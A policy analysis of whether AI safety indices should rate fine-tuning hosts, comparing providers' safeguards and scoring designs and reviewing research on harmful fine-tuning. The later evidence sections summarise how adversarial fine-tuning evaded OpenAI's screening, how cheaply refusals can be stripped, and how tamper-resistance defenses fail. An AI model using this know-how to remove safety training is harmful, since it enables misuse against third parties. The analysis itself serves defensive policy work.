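Fireworks AI, whose founders include former Meta engineers, sells services for training and running open models. Its home page, *Own your specialized intelligence*, displays the logos of companies including Samsung, Uber and Microsoft. In *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*, Dina (2026) describes the company's bet that every business will build its own models instead of renting them from a big lab.

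The only usage figure to have surfaced also comes from Fireworks. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), the company said in July that custom work made up more than 95% of the 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) it serves. This shows that customized models are a large business, but not how much fine-tuning Fireworks does, because customers can train a model elsewhere and only run it on Fireworks.

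Most of the models that fine-tuning hosts offer come from a few developers, and the two main indices cover only some of these developers.

| Model family | Developer | Stanford's index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Hosts that tune it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Scored | Graded | Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Scored on o3 | Graded | Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
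| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Scored | Graded | Thinking Machines Lab |
| GLM | Z.ai | Did not respond | Graded | Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Declined | Not graded | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Not scored | Not graded | Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab |

A customer who tunes Kimi on Tinker is therefore using a developer and a host that neither index covers.

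Thinking Machines Lab could soon enter the indices as a developer. Its *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that the company trained from scratch. If Stanford applied its flagship rule to the company, it would score Inkling and leave out Tinker. But Fortune reports that the company earns its revenue from Tinker and does not aim to make money from Inkling.

### A similar service with less scrutiny

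A host that takes an uploaded training file holds nearly everything a closed-model vendor does, including the customer's account, the data, the finished model and usually payment details. In a theft at Fireworks, for example, attackers took billing information, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, according to *FireworksAI*, a page on the Chinese technology news site DoNews.

The comparison is weaker for services like Tinker. There the customer's own program calls four functions, which generate text from the model, compute how its weights should change, apply the change and save the result. Thinking Machines Lab has to process every training example to compute the changes, but it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance, so it would have to screen the data during training.

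Reinforcement learning makes screening even harder, because the model writes the answers and the customer's program only scores them. A customer could train a model to comply with harmful requests without writing any harmful answers. The host would have to work out what the customer was rewarding from the prompts, answers and scores. It could still test the trained model, since Tinker stores the saved models.

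These differences affect which safeguards are practical but don't explain why the ratings leave hosts out. The AI Safety Index has graded OpenAI and Google partly on how they protect models that customers tune on their platforms. If OpenAI offered to tune gpt-oss-120b, that service would belong in OpenAI's entry. Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab offer to tune OpenAI's open models, but no index assesses how these hosts protect the models they tune.

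The gap in scrutiny is easy to exaggerate, though, because the AI Safety Index contains very little about hosted fine-tuning even at the companies it grades. Adding hosts to the current indicator would only produce more entries stating that safety mitigations are in place. Rating hosts is worth the effort only if the raters also ask better questions.

### The last company able to intervene

When a customer fine-tunes an openly released model on a host's machines, the host is the only company in the chain that can refuse the job, test the tuned model and decline to run it.

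Opponents of rating hosts argue that a refused customer can train elsewhere, which is convincing for small models but less so for large ones. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Llama-2-7b take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, so its weights take up about a terabyte, and training takes more memory than storing them. Few people own machines with that much memory, and anyone who rents them still has to set up the training.

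Thinking Machines Lab writes that before Tinker, a customer had to hire an infrastructure team, find the processors, set up the software and debug failed runs. This is advertising and probably overstates the difficulty, but the company has direct experience. A host that advertises how much work it saves its customers cannot easily argue that refusing a customer makes no difference.

A customer refused by one host might go to another. This is a good argument against judging any single host by how many harmful jobs it turns away. It is also a reason to rate the leading hosts together, because an index that covered them all would at least show which ones don't screen their customers' data.

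The argument about intervention is strongest for customers who weaken a model by accident. The host has both the original and the tuned version and could run the same test on each. It also sees many fine-tuning jobs, so it could learn which kinds of data tend to weaken a model and warn customers before they start.

Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, are an exception. Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab both offer some for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* recommends them only to researchers and to customers who do all the later training themselves. A base model refuses few requests to begin with, so comparing its refusals before and after tuning would reveal little. A rating would have to treat fine-tuning jobs on base models separately, or a host could look careless for offering a standard research tool.

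### How Partnership on AI divides the work

Partnership on AI first wrote its guidance, published in 2023, for companies that develop models. Public commenters pressed it to consider everyone else involved, so it added guidance for companies that adapt, host and build on open models. For each recommended measure, it names the parties that should lead and sometimes others that should support them. The table applies five of the measures to fine-tuning hosts.

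| Measure | Who leads | Who supports | Nearest equivalent at a fine-tuning host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developers | Model adapters | Screening customers' training files |
| Safety and misuse evaluations | Developers | Model adapters, application developers | Testing the tuned model |
| Safeguards built into the model | Developers | Model adapters | Limiting how far training can weaken refusals |
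| Enforcing terms of use | Hosting services, application developers | None | Suspending or closing accounts |
| Transparency reports | Developers, hosting services, application developers | None | Publishing figures on refused jobs and closed accounts |

Companies like Together AI fit at least three of the coalition's categories, because they rent out computing power, help customers adapt models and run the results. The coalition's examples of hosting services are GitHub, Civitai and Hugging Face, which are mainly places to share files, and much of its advice to hosting services is about reviewing uploads and handling complaints. Its advice on training data and evaluation is mainly for developers. No measure directly covers a company that trains a model on a customer's behalf, although the coalition suggests that those who adapt models try to preserve the developer's safeguards.

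The coalition's reasoning supports rating hosts even where its categories do not fit them. It recommends that companies running models online monitor their use directly, because they have more control and visibility than a site that only offers downloads. A company that also does the training has even more of both. When developers cannot monitor how people use their models, the coalition says, hosting services should consider publishing transparency reports instead. These would cover total usage and violations while protecting users' privacy, and raters could use them to assess hosts.

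The wording is cautious, however. Hosting services "should consider" releasing reports, and the coalition acknowledges that nobody knows how many users prefer cloud services to running models themselves. The growth of Fireworks suggests that many businesses do, but it isn't evidence about people who want to misuse a model, since they have more reason to avoid a company that can watch them.

### Lessons from model marketplaces

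In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, Gorwa and Veale suggest that sites where people share models could become a "proportionate regulatory access point", where rules could have an effect without reaching every user. They argue that AI models are unusually hard for a platform to govern because a model can contain objectionable material, like a video, and is also an open-ended tool with many uses. These platforms also fall between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI.

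Fine-tuning hosts are in some ways a better access point than marketplaces. A host has paying customers, contracts with them and a record of each job, while a marketplace often knows little about its users, who may number in the hundreds of thousands. A host also acts before the altered model exists, whereas a marketplace usually receives a finished one.

Outsiders can learn much less about hosts than about model-sharing platforms. Anyone can search Civitai for models that make sexual deepfakes, as researchers have done, but outsiders can't search the models that Together AI's customers have trained, which the customers have good reasons to keep private. If a host trained a hundred models to help with fraud, journalists and researchers would probably find out only if someone leaked it or a victim traced the harm back. This is the best argument for asking hosts to disclose how they handle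 such jobs.

Gorwa and Veale were not writing about ratings, which are much weaker than regulation. But a rating is easier to introduce, because a research group can publish one without waiting for legislators to decide which body of law applies.

### The burden on small firms and open research

Rating fine-tuning hosts could harm the people who benefit most from open models. A small host would need staff time to answer the raters' questions, and more to build the safeguards they reward. Partnership on AI notes that tailored safety measures can require a lot of resources, especially from smaller organizations. If small hosts lost customers because of poor ratings, those customers would move to large hosts. A loose definition of a host could also include a university that lets outside researchers train models on its computers.

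The leading hosts, however, are large enough to answer ten questions. Fireworks raised $1.51 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $17.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026), and by October it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Nexithon Technologies puts Fireworks' annualized revenue in July at about $1 billion.

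Raters could also start with only the few largest commercial hosts, as Stanford's first index did with developers. This would leave out small hosts, and the least careful host may well be one of them. But small hosts are less likely to have the machines for the largest models, which customers would find hardest to train on their own.

Hosts may also be useful to open research. Özcan and colleagues recommend sandboxes, controlled environments in which researchers can work with a powerful model without holding its weights. A hosted training service that does not allow downloads is similar. If a developer considered a future model too risky to release openly, it could let trusted hosts offer fine-tuning of it, so researchers could still study and adapt it. A public rating could help the developer decide which hosts to trust.

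Hosts already get detailed questions from customers. Thinking Machines Lab says that customers in security-sensitive industries set a high bar, and that it met their demands with access controls, audit logs and encryption. Those customers have good reason to ask how a host protects their own data, but much less reason to ask what it does when another customer uploads instructions for fraud. The potential victims of that fraud have no contract with the host and no way to ask.

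## A separate rating for fine-tuning services

A rater could judge fine-tuning services instead of the companies behind them, comparing a host with a closed-model vendor only on the work they both do. Together AI's fine-tuning service, for example, does much the same job as the one Google sells for its Gemini models.

Nobody seems to have published a separate rating for fine-tuning services. The nearest precedent is Partnership on AI's guidance, which assigns duties to roles, so one company can have several roles. Its examples include Google as both a cloud provider and the developer of Gemma, and Scale AI as both a data supplier and a company that helps others modify models.

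### What the services have in common

A host and a closed-model vendor both accept a customer's examples, run the training and can test the result, so questions about these steps apply to both. Questions about how a developer collected its original training data or taught the model to refuse apply only to the vendor, so a rating of services would leave them out.

Output filters are harder to compare because Together AI's customers can run their tuned models on their own computers, while OpenAI's tuned models run only through its API. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), part of a Stanford guide for researchers, explains that Together AI gives customers either an adapter, a file of changes that works alongside the original weights, or a merged model that already includes the changes. Customers can also pay Together AI to run either one.

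A fair rating would ask about filters only for models on the provider's own machines and report separately whether customers can take the weights away. Marking Together AI down for not filtering a model that a customer had taken away would penalize it for working with open models, which was the complaint about the first version of AI Lab Watch. Dropping the question would leave the models that Together AI does run unexamined. Where customers can take the weights, testing the tuned model matters more because the provider can't catch problems later.

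### Three designs

| Design | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate table of services | The questions fit, and the developers' rankings stay as they are | Somebody has to run a new project and define a fine-tuning service |
| A rating for each model on each host | Shows when a host treats some models more carefully than others | Hundreds of combinations |
| Extra questions to developers about their main distribution channels | Uses an existing index and its contacts | Developers may not know the answers, and many hosts would never come up |

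A separate table of fine-tuning services could be short, and other raters could use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) already takes its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI and much of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch. It could also take its evidence on hosted fine-tuning from that table, which would improve some of its weakest entries.

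The main difficulty would be getting companies to answer. Even Wan and colleagues got reports from fewer than a third of the companies they contacted. A new project would probably do worse at first and have to rely on public documents. It would also need to include Google's and Amazon's services, or it could only compare hosts with one another.

The case for rating each model on each host is that safeguards depend on both. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is available through Google and Amazon. Customers who use it on Google Cloud must agree to share their prompts and the model's responses with Anthropic, which checks them for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps all traffic to the model for up to 30 days but does not share it with Anthropic.

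The rules also vary within a single host. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the traffic that its automated classifiers flag. That rule excludes the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. These policies cover the use of models, not their training, but they show that whether Bedrock monitors its customers can depend on the model.

This design could become unmanageable. Thinking Machines Lab alone has offered more than 30 models for fine-tuning. Four hosts with 30 models each would make 120 combinations, and five questions about each would require 600 answers, nearly twice the 333 entries in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. A rater could reduce the work by grouping models that a host treats alike. Amazon's page has three groups: Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, OpenAI's closed models, and everything else. With three groups per host, the total would fall to 60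 answers.

Monitoring is strictest for the most capable closed models, but customers mostly fine-tune open-weight or older ones. A single score for Bedrock based on its rules for Claude Fable 5 would therefore overstate how strictly Amazon monitors the models that customers usually fine-tune.

Adding questions for developers would take the least work. Stanford's index team already asks developers for their top five distribution channels, and on some indicators it gives credit to a developer that lacks the information but names the company that holds it. The team could also ask which of those channels offer fine-tuning and what safeguards each one applies. Developers of closed models may be able to get those channels to improve their safeguards, since Anthropic's condition for Google's customers shows that a developer can require monitoring as a condition of access. A developer that has published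 its weights has much less leverage.

But the question would miss some of the most popular models. Under the flagship rule, OpenAI would answer for o3, so the hosts that tune gpt-oss would never come up. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, is not in the index at all. And if Alibaba replied that it did not know and that the index should ask Together AI, it could earn the point without readers learning anything about Together AI's safeguards. The index team could instead pass the question on to the host.

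A separate table seems the best of the three options, with more than one row for a host whose rules differ between groups of models. The question to developers would be an easy way to find out which hosts belong in the table.

### Five questions for four services

The following table compares Amazon Bedrock, Together AI, Fireworks AI and Google's service for tuning Gemini on five questions. It is an illustration, not a rating. The answers come from Google's guides to tuning, filters and abuse monitoring; Amazon's page on abuse detection (the European Sovereign Cloud edition); Fireworks' page on secure training; and Together AI's terms of May 2026. "Silent" means the relevant documents do not address the question. "Not checked" means the answer may be in a document outside this set, such as Amazon's fine-tuning guides.

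| Question | Google | Amazon Bedrock | Together AI | Fireworks AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider screen uploaded data for harmful content? | Silent | Not checked | Not checked | Silent |
| Does it test the tuned model for safety? | Silent | Not checked | Not checked | Silent |
| Does it filter harmful outputs by default? | No, with two exceptions | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
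| Does it describe how it enforces its rules? | Yes | Yes | Silent, apart from reserving a right to act | Not checked |
| Has it published any result on how well its safeguards work? | Silent | Silent | Not checked | Silent |

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* is detailed enough to include the 128-character limit on a tuned model's name, but it includes no step in which Google checks what the training examples contain. Customers can have an evaluation run automatically after training, and they choose what it measures. Google's example asks for a fluency score. In its general advice on responsible use, Google Cloud recommends that customers "perform safety testing appropriate to your use case".

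The Future of Life Institute cited this guide in the grading sheets it shared with reviewers on June 3, 2026, as its source for the statement that Google had safety mitigations for tuned models. The current guide describes no such mitigations, though Google may have revised the guide since then, and Google may do more than it documents.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* is more informative. It describes fixed filters that block child sexual abuse material and personal information, the two exceptions in the table. Four other filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these four are off unless the customer turns them on, although a template further down the page still marks a medium setting as the default. The settings probably apply to tuned models too, because customers call a tuned model the same way as an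 ordinary Gemini model. A customer who wants a model that refuses nothing can therefore leave the four filters off.

The AI Safety Index assumes in its definition of hosted fine-tuning that such filters stay on, but four of Google's are off from the start.

Google Cloud describes its enforcement process from detection to account closure. It uses automated classifiers to look for violations, and if they flag suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Employees may then review the prompts and ask the customer for an explanation, and Google can suspend or close the account. However, customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from the logging by default. These are usually large customers, so the process may not reach some of the heaviest users.

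Amazon's account of enforcement is vaguer. AWS "may use" automated detection, may email a customer to ask about suspected violations, and may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. It may also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities. This is enough for a yes, though a strict scorer could object that "may" does not commit AWS to any of these steps.

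Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* shows how a provider can be open about one subject and silent about another. It explains where a customer's data goes during training, how long the company keeps each file and how to have it deleted. Customers can keep the dataset in their own cloud storage and let Fireworks read it there, or they can use the company's Training API without uploading a file. With the API, they break the examples into tokens on their own computers and send them in batches, which Fireworks processes but does not keep as a dataset.

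Fireworks could still screen the data by turning the tokens back into text and checking each batch as it arrives, but it does not state on the page whether it does. The company's privacy policy for models in use probably affects enforcement more. By default, Fireworks never writes prompts or responses to permanent storage, so its staff could not review a customer's past conversations to investigate a complaint, although a live filter would still work. This privacy would appeal to fraudsters as well as to legitimate customers such as banks.

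Together AI sells evaluations alongside its fine-tuning service, but it advertises them as a way to measure model quality, much as Google does.

Some providers do answer the first two questions clearly. Microsoft documents its automatic check of training files, and OpenAI documents the 13 categories in which it tests tuned models. A rating that compared these two services with the four in the table would show customers which questions they can reasonably expect a provider to answer.

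### Scoring the answers twice

Each question has three possible outcomes. A provider can answer yes, admit that the answer is no, or say nothing. If Y is the number of yes answers and N the number of admitted noes, the two scores are:

Disclosure = Y + N

Safeguards = Y

The disclosure score follows Stanford's rule of giving a service as much credit for saying it lacks a safeguard as for saying it has one. The table gives zero for any item that a service doesn't address or that wasn't checked, so the scores are minimums.

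| Service | Yes | Admitted no | Disclosure score | Safeguards score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Together AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fireworks AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google and Amazon tie on safeguards. Google scores higher on disclosure only because it states that most of its filters are off by default.

The scores could easily change, and with only five questions, a single judgment can change who comes first. If Amazon's other documents supported a yes on the three unchecked questions, Bedrock would have four points on both measures and overtake Google. A lenient scorer could give Google's two fixed filters a yes, which would put Google ahead on safeguards as well. Another scorer could treat Google's advice about safety testing as an admission that it leaves the testing to customers, and raise its disclosure score to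 three.

The enforcement question is also weak in the safeguards column, because a provider earns a point for describing a process even if it never uses it. A serious rating would require evidence of use, such as the number of accounts closed in a year.

If Fireworks announced that it does not screen data, test tuned models or filter outputs, its disclosure score would rise from 0 to 3, the highest of the four services, and its safeguards score would stay at 0. The difference between a service's two scores is N, the number of safeguards it admits to lacking. A service can therefore score higher than another on disclosure but lower on safeguards only if it has admitted to lacking more safeguards.

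A rater can publish both scores. Readers can then take the disclosure score and subtract the other score to see how many safeguards a provider admits it lacks, or subtract the disclosure score from five to see how many questions it has left unanswered. They could not work out either number from a single combined score.

### How to treat a silent provider

The scoring method also affects whether a provider has any reason to disclose its practices. The table shows what happens when a provider confirms that it screens training data, admits that it does not, or says nothing.

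| Method | Confirms screening | Admits no screening | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score | One point | One point | No point |
| Safeguards score | One point | No point | No point |
| Share of answered questions with a yes | Raises the score | Lowers the score | No effect |
| The AI Safety Index's approach | Counts in its favor | Counts against it | Reviewers may assume that it offers no fine-tuning |

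A provider with no safeguards raises its disclosure score by admitting that it has none. Under the safeguards score, the admission adds no points and might produce an embarrassing headline, so the provider's best choice is to say nothing. Readers then cannot tell a careless host from a careful one that has not documented its safeguards.

Scoring only the questions that a provider has answered gives the worst results of all, though it seems fairer because it does not treat missing information as failure. Google would score 50%, with one yes from two answers, and Amazon would score 100%, with one yes from one. Google would rank below Amazon because it had been honest about its filters. Together AI and Fireworks, with no answers, would have no score.

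The AI Safety Index treats fine-tuning as unavailable when a company publishes nothing about it. This rule could hardly apply to a host, which has to advertise fine-tuning to sell it. It would be a mistake for raters to give hosts the same benefit of the doubt on individual safeguards by assuming that unmentioned ones exist. Hosts have good commercial reasons to publicize a safeguard that customers would value, so silence is weak evidence that the safeguard is missing.

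It is better to ask providers about gaps in their documentation. Wan and colleagues send companies their draft scores and invite corrections, and a rater of fine-tuning services could similarly send each provider five questions and a deadline. If a provider did not reply, the table could record that it had declined to answer, which would be more informative than a gap in its documentation.

Some providers will have a legitimate reason for saying little about their screening, because publishing exactly which content it catches would help customers write training files that evade it. But the questions here cover only whether a check exists and how well it works. A host could answer both without revealing the method, for example by reporting what share of a standard set of harmful training files it rejected.

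## Evidence on whether host safeguards and public ratings make a difference

A rating that gives hosts credit for screening training files and testing tuned models is useful only if those measures catch something and the rating leads hosts to adopt them. Since 2025, researchers have measured fairly well what screening and testing catch, but they know much less about what refused customers do next or how companies respond to ratings.

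### What screening and testing catch

Providers mostly check the training file. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), they run classifiers on it and reject files with too much harmful content.

Attackers have repeatedly evaded this kind of screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced eight published attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight got past the existing defenses and produced models that gave harmful answers. The result shows that a skilled attacker could get through, but not what share of harmful jobs OpenAI stops, because the team chose attacks that worked.

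The team then built a better check, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with tools to read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The agent gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. For comparison, the team tuned five models on harmless material, such as the Alpaca instructions and text in Kashmiri. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools.

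A provider using such an agent has to decide which scores count as suspicious. A lower cutoff catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. The table shows the share of attacks caught at three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard 330 requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
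| The file, both models, and the 330 requests adapted to what the file contains | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the full set of tools caught nearly three times as many attacks as the standard requests alone. A rating that gave a point for any test of tuned models would therefore give a weak check the same credit as a much stronger one.

The 56.2% figure is fragile, though, because the agent ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. When the team allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught 6.2% of attacks, while the simpler setup in the third row caught 45.3%. A host would probably do better with the simpler setup until someone repeats the experiment with many more harmless models.

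Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden if attacks are rare. If one job in 1,000 is malicious (a guess, since no host seems to have published the real share), then at a 1% false alarm rate the agent would flag about ten honest customers in every 1,000 jobs and catch the attacker slightly more than half the time. That is about 18 false alarms for every attack caught, which is manageable if a flag leads to human review but not if it leads to automatic refusal.

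Some of the agent's false alarms are useful because they flag harmless jobs whose training accidentally weakened the model's safeguards. John Schulman, one of the paper's three authors, works at Thinking Machines Lab, and the team has released the agent's code. A rater could reasonably ask the company whether it audits Tinker jobs in a similar way.

Other researchers are improving the screening itself. *GradShield* (2026) compared OpenAI's moderation scores with a new score that estimates how much training on an example would damage a model's safeguards. The new score separated the subtler harmful datasets from ordinary ones, but the moderation scores could not, because OpenAI designed them to detect explicitly harmful content.

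*DataShield* (2026) found that a model tuned on ordinary, harmless data could still recognize harmful requests but had become more compliant in general. This supports Qi and colleagues' explanation that training for helpfulness weakens a model's tendency to refuse, over their alternative explanation that the model forgets its earlier training. A model tuned without the examples that pushed it furthest toward compliance kept its safeguards much better.

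A provider could also prune a model, by deleting selected weights, before fine-tuning it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this on three open-weight models, using Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, for the tuning. It graded their answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. Without pruning, the tuned models scored between 0.20 and 0.30. Versions pruned before tuning scored 88%, 59% and 32% lower. The benefit was smallest for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but hosts now offer models many times that size.

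The extra computation is not a good reason for hosts to ignore these methods. The defense in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), which constrains the training run, takes 52 seconds on four high-end processors to prepare about 8,000 examples. The paper describes this as almost negligible compared with the computation needed for training.

Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on how its effects are measured. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) found that harmful tuning substantially reduced refusals under every defense tested, but a keyword-based harm score fell after the attack for two of the defenses and stayed the same for another. The paper concluded that the keyword score was unreliable by itself and reported both the refusal rate and a moderation score for the content of the answers. A model can refuse less often and still give less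 harmful answers, so a host could make its safeguards look good by publishing only the more flattering measure.

To measure how much hosts' safeguards help, researchers would have to submit the same harmful and ordinary files to each leading host, train the same models on those files without safeguards, and compare how harmful the resulting models are. The harmful files should include both crude and sophisticated attacks, since a host could stop nearly all of the crude ones and almost none of the sophisticated ones.

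### The price of training elsewhere

For small and medium-sized models, computing costs would rarely stop a customer refused by one host from training elsewhere. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) gives the rental price of an A100, a data-center processor, as $1.99 an hour. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study comparing ways to fine-tune models, took 109 hours on rented gaming processors and cost $88.60, including pilots and follow-up experiments.

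Removing a model's refusals takes less computing than most legitimate projects. *Token Buncher* (2025) estimates that teaching a model to follow instructions from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 processor-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as the paper's harmful fine-tuning. The harmful job would therefore take slightly under two processor-hours, or about $4 at the A100 price. The true cost depends on the processor and the size of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200.

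Hosted fine-tuning is not obviously cheaper than tuning a model without a host. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers paid OpenAI $37.95 to tune GPT-4o mini on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca. Customers therefore probably choose a host more for convenience than for cheap computing.

Skill is a more plausible obstacle than price, because careless training can ruin a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B as compliant with harmful requests as possible, with no effort to preserve its other abilities. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would answer dangerous questions but often get the answers wrong.

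A customer refused by a host may not need to train anything, however. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. For *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), researchers reviewed small models published on Hugging Face and tested some, including models tuned on harmful data and models altered to stop refusing. They deliberately favored well-documented examples, so their sample doesn't show how common such models are. It also doesn't show where the owners trained them, and some may have used a host.

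Most of this evidence is about models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the Llama model in the $200 experiment. Nobody seems to have published the cost of removing the safeguards from a model that large without a host. The nearest evidence is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI trained its own gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. But few customers refused by a host could match OpenAI's expertise and machines.

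### Protections built into the weights

If developers could build lasting safeguards into a model's weights, customers would gain much less by leaving a careful host. Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether safeguards last, attacking 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

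For each model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of training settings. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on the knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous. At least one attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83, so greater size alone did not protect the model.

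The team also applied seven published defenses to three models. On two of the models, four of the defenses changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Another, TAR, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A hardened model released by TAR's inventors did better in the worst case. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept.

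Defenses worked better against a weaker attack, in which the team limited the training length and made only 2% of the data harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it reduced a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, every model still scored at least 0.82.

This matters for hosts because they can limit how long a customer trains and screen out much of the harmful data, which may keep an attack weak enough for these defenses to resist. No one can do this for a customer with a private copy of the model. A host could also add defenses that work during or after training, which Hossain and colleagues consider practical mainly for commercial services.

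Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. According to Casper and colleagues, this protection is more durable when the filter targets whole fields of science than when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks in some experiments, but one version did not work on gpt-oss.

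Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) adds that Moonshot kept general coding skills and wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

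Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A customer with suitable data could try to train the missing skills back into the model. For a model with about three trillion parameters, the customer would probably need a host, and the host could notice the attempt.

A controlled trial could show how much a host helps people fine-tune models. Researchers would recruit people with different levels of skill and ask them to fine-tune models of several sizes, including a hardened one, for a harmless purpose. Some would use a host and others would rent machines. A harmless purpose would be enough because the main practical obstacles are the same as for a harmful one. To learn whether refused customers go elsewhere, researchers would also need hosts to publish how many jobs they refuse and, if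 possible, to survey those customers.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

The best evidence that ratings influence AI companies comes from the 2024 edition of Stanford's transparency index. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. The eight developers also scored in 2023 all improved, by an average of 19 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI one.

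Companies published much of this information because the index team asked for it, so the index clearly had some effect on disclosure. There is less reason to think it changed how companies build or protect their models. Wan and colleagues note that the new information was concentrated in three areas. One was the use of human labor to create training data, and several companies clarified that they used none, which required no change in practice. Another was how companies enforce their usage policies, which is closer to what a rating of hosts would cover. But Bommasani and colleagues found very little progress on evaluations of safety measures, the topic nearest to fine-tuning safeguards.

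In 2025 the average score fell back to about 41, and half as many companies wrote their own reports. The harder test probably explains only part of these declines. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest sign of a real retreat is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that does not depend on how the index scores companies.

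Bommasani and colleagues caution that it is notoriously difficult to establish why companies change their behavior. They cite two studies of other indices. One, published in 2022, examined an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The researcher read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence.

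The other study is better evidence because it had a comparison group. In 2017 researchers found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those three systems, along with two from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had not covered. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon's and Kairos's had gaps like those found in the first audit. This suggests that companies respond more to public criticism of their own products than to criticism of their competitors, so rating OpenAI might do little to change Together AI. But five systems are a small sample, and the audits measured how well products worked, whereas Stanford's index scores what companies disclose.

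No company seems to have attributed a change in its fine-tuning practices to a rating. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private after the Future of Life Institute recommended more caution about releases, but the timing does not show that the advice caused the decision. OpenAI has given no reason for closing its fine-tuning service. Moonshot removed hacking data from its model although neither Stanford's 2025 index nor the AI Safety Index rated the company, so companies can have other reasons to act.

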